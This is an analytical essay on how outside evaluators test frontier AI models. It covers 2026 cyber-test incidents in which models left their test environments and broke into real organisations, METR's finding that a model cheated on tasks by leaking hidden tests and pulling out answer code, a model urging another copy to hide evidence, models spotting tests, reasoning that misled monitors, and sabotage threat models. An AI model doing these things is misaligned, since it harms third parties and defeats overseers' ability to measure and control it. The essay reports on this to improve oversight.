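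The discovery began with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from one of its own isolated test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and started checking its past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

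Irregular then told its other customers. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Google heard in late July about three incidents from May, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. The table shows how the news spread.

| Developer | How the developer found out | When the public found out | The developer's first explanation |
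|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of past runs | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular, which left internet access open |
| OpenAI | From Irregular | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Probably from Irregular, which says it notified all relevant developers in late July | 5 August, hours after a press report | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | From Irregular | 18 September, through a press report | A bug in the test environment |

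Routine monitoring had caught none of this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The special review was incomplete as well. On 2 September the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic hadn't said whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed along with a whole batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch in August, about seven months after the incident, while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts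 of many kinds and reported no other case as severe.

In an evaluation that began on 25 July, UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions outside the simulated networks. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and that the institute contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI made mistakes too, since it hadn't told the models what they were allowed to do online. But it caught the problem in three days because it was monitoring a connection it knew was open, whereas Irregular's customers believed their tests had no connection, and the problem there lasted for months.

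### Who accepted responsibility

Meta attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reported by The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Anthropic was more generous, saying that both companies could have checked the internet connections and monitored the runs better, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits Anthropic to making repairs but doesn't settle who is legally liable.

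In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular admitted that its engineers had mistakenly given a fictional target company a name that matched a real internet domain, and that their usual background check had missed the match. It also said that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. That explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved the shared name. The incidents did have the open internet connection in common.

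The number of incidents is also unclear. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but readers can't calculate a total without knowing how many simulations it ran. The Record noted that Irregular's post used words such as "several" and "a handful" and gave no count.

It is also unclear whether the open connection was a simple technical error. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which its prompt told the model there was no internet connection, but the environment Irregular built had one. Each company may have thought its part was correct. A joint check of the prompt against the environment would have exposed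 the contradiction, but there was little time for one. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete at least thousands of simulations.

Developers are responsible for how their models behave. Irregular argues that the main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have got in. This is a fair point about the models' ability but not about their behaviour. Google says its model stopped in all three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

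In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's training. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted signs of the real internet in a biased way and had acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both causes mattered, so Meta's statement, which blamed the whole episode on Irregular's configuration, leaves out the developer's share of the responsibility.

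Google's case raises the separate question of who decides whether an incident becomes public. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had decided against disclosure because the intrusions hadn't harmed the companies concerned. Those companies received a warning. But the claim that no harm occurred came from Google, whose model had broken in, and nobody outside could question it for about four months after the incidents.

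### Terms for a commissioning contract

These cases suggest seven matters that a contract for a commissioned test should settle: ownership, access to the answers, disclosure of funding, containment, logging, incident reporting and liability. Some of the suggestions below come from the companies and government guidance, and the others are inferences from what went wrong.

A developer that pays for a test can reasonably own it, provided the evaluator keeps some rights. Epoch kept the most important one, the right to test any model and publish the result. But it could not show the problems to an independent checker without OpenAI's consent. Few FrontierMath problems are public, so a contract could let a named reviewer examine the rest in confidence and report any errors.

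The contract should limit access to the answers and ban both training on the problems and using them to choose between versions of a model or to generate similar exercises. The evaluator should keep the held-out problems and their answers private until it runs the test, and the set should be ready before anyone announces a score. Even then, a developer that runs the model on its own servers could record the questions, so a held-out set loses some value each time the evaluator uses it.

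The simplest contract term is funding disclosure. The evaluator should be free to name the funder from the first day. Before contributors write anything, they should be told who is paying and who will see their work. Disclosure lets contributors decline to take part and lets readers consider the funding when they judge the results, though it doesn't remove the conflict of interest that payment creates.

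For containment, there is now a published model. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows internally:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
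- The evaluator confirms that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another route.
- The prompt states what is in and out of scope, as instructions rather than descriptions.

The last practice directly addresses the contradiction in the July incidents. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model may then treat real websites as part of the simulation. Irregular plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run, since people register new domains all the time. A contract could go further and require one person from each company to sign the same description of the setup.

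Logging a cyber test is hard because the test is full of attacks by design, so ordinary security tools flag much of what the model is supposed to do. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the past incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Records of network traffic don't depend on what the model writes, but someone has to read them, and a contract should name that person in advance. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs for Anthropic's tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

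The records also need to last. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, proposes that a customer should be able to ask, months later, whether its tests used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. To answer, the vendor would need to record the version and settings of each run, who approved them and what changed. One vendor served four of the largest developers, so a single faulty setup could affect all of them. With such records, that vendor could have quickly told each customer which runs to examine.

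A contract should set deadlines for reporting incidents to the other party, the affected organisation and the authorities. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" limits set by its operator. The word "implicit" matters because none of Anthropic's prompts in the four incidents had stated which systems were in scope. The guidance also covers near-misses and recommends that companies share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company in Google's position could still decide that disclosure wasn't appropriate, so a contract needs a firmer rule.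 The contract should also let the vendor publish its own findings by a fixed date. Irregular held back its report until the relevant customers had made their statements, out of respect for what it called their processes.

Liability is the least developed of the seven. In their public accounts, the companies describe causes and repairs, but not who pays if an affected organisation loses data or has to rebuild its systems. That organisation isn't a party to the contract. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga similarly complains that the October guidance is written for those who train and test AI agents, while the victims were doing neither.

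A fair division would make each party answer for what it controls. The vendor would answer for an environment that departed from the signed setup, and the developer for the model, the removal of its safeguards and any prompt it wrote. But an outsider whose systems a model has entered can't tell which of the two made the mistake, so it should be able to claim from the developer, which will usually have more money and could then recover the vendor's share. Irregular, for example, was reportedly worth $450 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, a small fraction of the value of any of these four customers. Unlimited liability would drive smaller evaluators, including nonprofits, out of the riskiest tests and give those that remained a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. Capping the vendor's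 liability unless it concealed an incident would reduce both problems.

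## Tests that evaluators design and run themselves

An evaluator that writes its own test keeps the developer from controlling the questions, the scoring rule and the threshold. But before a release only the developer can supply the model, so the developer decides which version the evaluator tests, how much of it the evaluator can see and for how long. These terms largely determine how useful the result is.

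### How a test before release runs

The evaluator and developer first agree on a scope, which is usually much narrower than whether the model is safe. In 2025, METR examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could automate AI research, copy itself and survive outside its developer's control, or carry out strategic sabotage, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. A year later, its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 covered only the automation of AI research. The agreement also sets confidentiality rules and any right the developer has to approve the report.

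The developer then gives the evaluator access, normally through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Testing an early snapshot, or a version that refuses dangerous requests, can make the model look weaker than it is. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of June 2026, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning.

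The next step is elicitation. The evaluator connects the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. A poorly suited harness can lower the model's scores, so the developer's advice is useful, though it gives the developer some influence over the test. OpenAI, for example, sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Trial runs then show which tasks are broken and which the model refuses. After the full set of runs, someone has to read many of the transcripts, because a model can get the right answer by cheating.

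The developer normally sees the results before the public does. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to Lucas Sato on LessWrong, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. Six days is long enough to decide to postpone a launch, but hardly long enough to fix a problem and retest the model. The results then appear in the developer's system card, on the evaluator's website or both.

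### Model access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that people tend to group together as "access": what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine the first two into three proposed access levels.

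| Level | Model access | Information | Releases it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the reasoning visible or safeguards off | Minimal, such as the system prompt, a list of safeguards and yes-or-no statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see the probability of each possible next word and some internal activity, and train the model further on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as the methods, sample sizes and margins of error of internal tests | Large jumps in ability |
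| AL3 | White-box: see all internal activity and train the model further in any way | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Deeper access lets evaluators learn more from their tests. When a model answers a multiple-choice question once, the evaluator learns only whether it was right. Seeing the probability the model gave the right answer, such as 40%, provides much more information per question and makes the score vary less from run to run. If evaluators can train the model further, they can also bring out an ability that the model hides or that its safety training suppresses. The risk for the developer is that an outsider who studies those probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk with tools that run on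 their own servers, on-site work and expiring accounts, though some of the technical tools are still awkward to use.

In this scheme, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box, the lowest level, even though it included a version without safeguards and a view of the model's reasoning. The arrangement looks generous by the standards of 2023, but a developer could give evaluators much more access.

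Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had argued with other colleagues in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on how clever their prompts are, and they can easily miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour). Some evaluators can now see models' reasoning and have longer access, so "query-only" testing can find more in 2026 than it could in 2024. The argument still holds for backdoors and hidden abilities. But METR's biggest difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol came from the test tasks and the model's cheating, and access to the model's internals wouldn't obviously have solved that.

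The time evaluators get before a release varies widely. Some get more than 20 business days, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations. According to NPR, SecureBio had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra, a model released in September 2026, but cut down its plans and ended up with four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators' working conditions that describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators have to rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

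An evaluator with three weeks or less of access mostly has to use the tests it already has. It can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design a new method or repeat a test that went wrong. Developers reasonably object to longer periods because a model may change so much in its last month that the evaluator tests something the public never gets. An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by developing its tests on an early snapshot and repeating the most important ones on the final version, which requires two periods of access but delays release less.

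### How many runs a clean result needs

Short access does the most damage when a test finds nothing. If a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator who does 300 runs has about a 26% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). If the evaluator misses it, the developer could truthfully report that outside testing had found no problem. With 3,000 runs, the chance of seeing the failure rises to about 95%.

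When an evaluator sees no failures in n runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each run takes eight hours and the evaluator can keep 20 going at once. It completes 60 runs a day, so 300 runs take five days and 3,000 take 50. Twenty business days of access, or about four weeks, would allow 1,680 runs and an 81% chance of seeing the failure. More computing power would help as much as more time here, as long as the developer's usage limits allow it.

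Some failures are rarer still. There were six intrusions in Anthropic's 141,006 cyber test runs, or about one in 23,500. An evaluator sampling from the same mix of tests would have needed around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, which is more than anyone gets in a week. It would have been much more efficient to look for the conditions that made the failure likely, such as an open internet connection, and test the model under those.

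All of this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. If it recognises tests and behaves well only in them, no number of runs will reveal the problem. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam went further, warning in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. A failure that does show up is much easier to interpret, since one clear case proves that the model can behave that way.

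### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model software tasks of known length and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. To locate h, METR needs enough tasks around and above that length, including some that the model fails. This has become a problem for the strongest models, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

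METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on these tasks at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model revealed information about the task's hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, each treating such attempts differently.

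| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Sometimes it probably could have and took the shortcut because it was there, so 11.3 hours may be too low. But any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success and raises the figure. The main argument for the standard rule is that METR also used it for earlier models, though the comparison gets worse when one model cheats far more than the others.

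Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for long tasks it hadn't really solved. Few failures then remain among the longest tasks, so the curve reaches one half only at a length far beyond any task in the suite. The 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is an extrapolation that METR considers well outside the range its tasks can reliably measure.

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

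METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, entirely because of how METR classified the same set of runs. METR also thinks the prompts in its harness and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions might have changed even the 11.3-hour figure.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, but it's a weaker independent check than it looks, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's numbers after its own test failed to produce a usable one.

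The cheating was probably the more valuable result. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the model misbehaving in internal use, including trying to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and OpenAI told METR about these incidents. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI detects and reports clumsy misbehaviour, it would plausibly detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid getting caught.

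The reasoning is sound up to a point, though it can sound as if every outcome supports the same worry. Visible misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works on visible misbehaviour, but it's much weaker evidence about a model that hides its aims well, which is the case METR most wants to rule out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who is more confident about current models, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that they don't game their tasks to pursue any goal far beyond the task itself.

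METR says that a traditional test before release can't establish whether training is teaching models to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer's staff can also use a model for months before the public gets it, and a January 2025 post in METR's *Updates* argues that testing before release is therefore an inadequate framework for managing the risk. METR has looked for some of the missing evidence in other ways, such as by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

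### Five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR asked whether the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

The evaluation used five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a test of conceptual reasoning on a collection of rated arguments. Long tasks like the speedrun are much closer to real research than short programming exercises are, and evaluators can see from the transcripts how a model goes wrong over many hours. But with only five tasks, choosing different ones could easily change the result.

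METR found Claude Opus 5.5 moderately better than Claude Fable 5.1, with no sudden jump, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. On long tasks, the model still showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that external testing was "consistent with" its own finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. That wording is accurate, but readers could easily read too much into it. METR says its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it didn't assess the model's alignment. Testing the model also provides only limited evidence on METR's second question, because the answer depends on what Anthropic's staff had been doing with AI for months. Answering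 it properly would require internal records.

The measurement problem has persisted. In November, METR published an account of tests on models already available to the public, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Asking the developer for assurances

Evaluators can ask a developer to vouch for what they can't test. For GPT-5, METR used what it called an assurance checklist, which listed points it wanted OpenAI to make statements on. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki. If OpenAI had run a similar test with better elicitation and got ten hours, METR's estimate would be badly misleading, and METR would have to rely on OpenAI to disclose this because its own data wouldn't show it.

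Charnock and colleagues cite an attestation OpenAI gave METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. They treat such a yes-or-no answer as the minimal form of disclosure about internal tests. It takes the developer little effort and reveals almost no secrets. The evaluator can't check it, but a specific false statement in writing is riskier for a company than silence, if only because employees who know better may speak up.

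An evaluator that relies on a developer's assurance can conclude only that the model is probably safe in this respect if what the developer said is true. Readers can judge that conclusion only if they know what the developer said, and in the GPT-5 case they mostly don't. Sato said that METR's redactions included further details of the checklist, its specific language, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep its answers private, but an evaluator could publish a standard list of questions without revealing anything about a particular model. Readers would then at least see which points the developer had addressed and which it had left open.

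By June 2026, METR was using a longer questionnaire from its work on company-wide risk, and OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Government institutes

Government bodies run the same kind of test with different resources. The two most prominent are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. Because they are publicly funded, they don't need fees or free computing from the companies they test, and they don't lose a customer when they report an unwelcome finding. Staff with security clearance can also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons or cyber operations. Without that knowledge, an evaluator may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. But when an institute relies on classified knowledge, it can't publish the most important part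 of its reasoning.

In a finding quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, UK AISI judged that Claude Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was already inside, and that it was modestly weaker overall than Mythos 5. This gives the public a description of a real-world danger, which is more useful than a benchmark percentage, but outsiders have to take much of the judgement on trust.

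Public funding doesn't solve the access problem. UK AISI was as short of time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Apollo Research, which has no government behind it. In another set of tests, the institute placed four models in simulated work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's full reasoning would have been especially useful because the tests looked for hidden motives. As long as developers can choose whether to give access, a government institute has to negotiate for it like other evaluators, though a developer may be more reluctant to refuse a government.

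When governments test AI models together, the institute that designs a task isn't always the one that runs it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the roles of ten institutes in three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluator can use its own judgement on methods and findings, run and repeat the tests, and keep the work going over time. An institute that only contributes tasks does not meet these conditions.

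### Testing without the developer

An evaluator can avoid negotiating with the developer by waiting until a model is public. METR lists 15 model reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, all from the first half of 2025, cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and are labeled "No company involvement". CAISI also published tests of DeepSeek models in 2025, comparing them with American ones. CAISI has no commercial tie to the companies in that comparison, but its government has an interest in the result.

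DeepSeek and Qwen have released the weights of many of their models, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. This gives any evaluator with enough computing power white-box access with no deadline. It can inspect a model's internals, train it further and keep testing for months. That is in effect more access than OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the developer has never spoken to the evaluator. The evaluator can also publish whatever it likes, but it lacks information such as what the model was trained on and what the developer's own tests found. Its tests also come too late to affect the release, and nobody can reverse the release of downloadable weights.

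Public models that stay on the developer's servers are harder to test this way. Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may leave the evaluator with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. For a rare failure, those limits bring back the problem of the 300 clean runs. But unlike a test before release, such a test has the advantage of examining the product people actually use, with its safeguards in place.

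### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Testing without permission also carries personal risks. Researchers who probe models can lose their accounts or face legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note. A researcher who tries to get a model to explain a cyber attack looks much like a criminal who wants to carry one out, and the developer's terms of use often forbid both. In 2024, these risks led Shayne Longpre and colleagues to call for a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research (the legal part) or suspend their accounts for it (the technical part).

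The strongest reason for this protection is that without it, developers can influence which findings become public. A developer can grant access to evaluators it trusts and refuse it to those who might embarrass it. If everyone else risks a ban or a lawsuit, the public hears mainly from testers the developer has chosen, which can skew the findings even if each tester is honest. Software companies face a similar problem with people who look for security holes, and many promise not to sue those who follow published rules, such as reporting a hole privately before publishing it.

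The obvious objection is that anyone can claim good faith. A developer that had to tolerate every self-described researcher would find it harder to stop real attackers, and a mistake could do great harm if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. To reduce this risk, testers could be required to register in advance through a university or another trusted body, keep hazardous outputs private, and report serious findings to the developer first. Testers whose accounts were banned could then have a right to appeal to someone other than the developer. Registration would exclude some capable amateurs, but that is probably acceptable for the most dangerous subjects.

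A developer's promise is also limited because it can waive only the developer's own claims, and the cyber incidents of 2026 made this limit more important. If a tester's AI agent gets out of its test environment and enters someone else's computer system, the owner of that system can still go to court or to the police. Protecting the tester would require a change in the law, and such protection would be hard to justify for a tester who hadn't taken the basic precaution of cutting off the internet connection.

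## Outside review of a developer's own risk report

In a risk report, a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sets out its evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for reports that Anthropic's safety framework might later require. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews covering four of Anthropic's reports, enough to show what outside review can find.

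### Three ways to confirm a developer's findings

The Frontier Model Forum divides confirmation into replication, methodology review and what it calls holistic review, which covers the whole argument.

| Form | What the reviewer does | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Runs the developer's test again | Coding mistakes, biased scoring, results that depend on small changes in the prompt | A test that measures the wrong thing |
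| Methodology review | Examines the test's design, scoring and statistics | Textbook questions that stand in for dangerous skills, gaps in coverage, tests that are too easy or too hard | Mistakes in how the developer ran the test |
| Review of the whole argument | Follows the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion | Unstated assumptions, selective or circular arguments, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Wrong or missing evidence, safeguards that work worse in practice than on paper |

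Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 20% on a test of laboratory planning and concludes that it can't help anyone make a virus. If a bug marked correct answers as wrong, replication should reveal it. A reviewer of the methodology would notice if the questions were about textbook facts instead of planning. If the test was good but covered only one of the steps in making a virus, a reviewer of the whole argument should see that the score doesn't support the conclusion. But all three reviewers could miss a second test on which the model scored 70% if the developer never mentioned it.

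METR's work on OpenAI's gpt-oss was a methodology review. It took place while OpenAI could still change its experiments, which is when the Forum thinks such reviews are most valuable. OpenAI's system card lists which recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it rejected, and in October 2025 METR published its own account of what it had recommended and how OpenAI had followed up.

### The summer 2025 pilot

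Anthropic's first report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways a model could do this, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

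METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher autonomy threshold. METR could also ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

METR then gave Anthropic an assurance checklist similar to the one it had used for GPT-5, and this time it published the questions, but not the answers. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance seen inside the company. It also asked whether training had penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its reasoning. Such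 training may teach a model to leave these thoughts out of its written reasoning while still acting on them, which would make monitoring look more reliable than it is.

METR asked Anthropic to let its own staff read the answers, and it sought interviews with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. One interview is very weak evidence about a whole company, although the possibility of interviews may have discouraged careless answers.

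Anthropic first answered that there was negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked how it knew, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without needing to write any of it down. The model might also recognise a test without writing that down. METR thought a model with such limited abilities was unlikely to commit serious sabotage this way. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

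### Four criteria for redactions

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR used the same four criteria for the pilot and for the report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March.

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer for the pilot | METR's answer for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the developer remove, and how much? | Small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
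| Justification | Are the public reasons for the removals right? | Yes: preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets | Mostly, though one label could have been more precise |
| Balance | Do the removals fairly balance the company's interests against the public's? | Yes | Yes, though part of one passage could have been public at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the removals matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Only details of how far Anthropic had scaled up training and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to the assessment | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

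Materiality is the most useful criterion for ordinary readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the weakest part of the argument. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic revised the public version of the pilot to describe the missing information about training scale and the differences between models.

But the criteria apply only to passages that were in the report before redaction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (on Opus 4.6) notes that Anthropic also shared various facts in private messages, and that METR didn't assess whether the report should have included each of them. A developer could therefore meet the redaction criteria and still leave an important fact out of its report.

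### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave METR the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised its report. METR then published reviews of both versions. The second review lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones, but METR recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Publishing both is a good solution because the developer gets credit for its corrections and readers can still see how good its reasoning was before an outsider helped.

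METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios that METR expected the model to recognise. The tests had also missed some misbehaviour. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

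Anthropic's private answers removed some of METR's objections but also raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. METR downgraded its objection because people had also checked the unscanned tasks. Anthropic also disclosed problems with the method of a sabotage test, which meant that the model was probably less capable of secret sabotage than the reported score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had unnoticed problems.

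### A survey of 16 people

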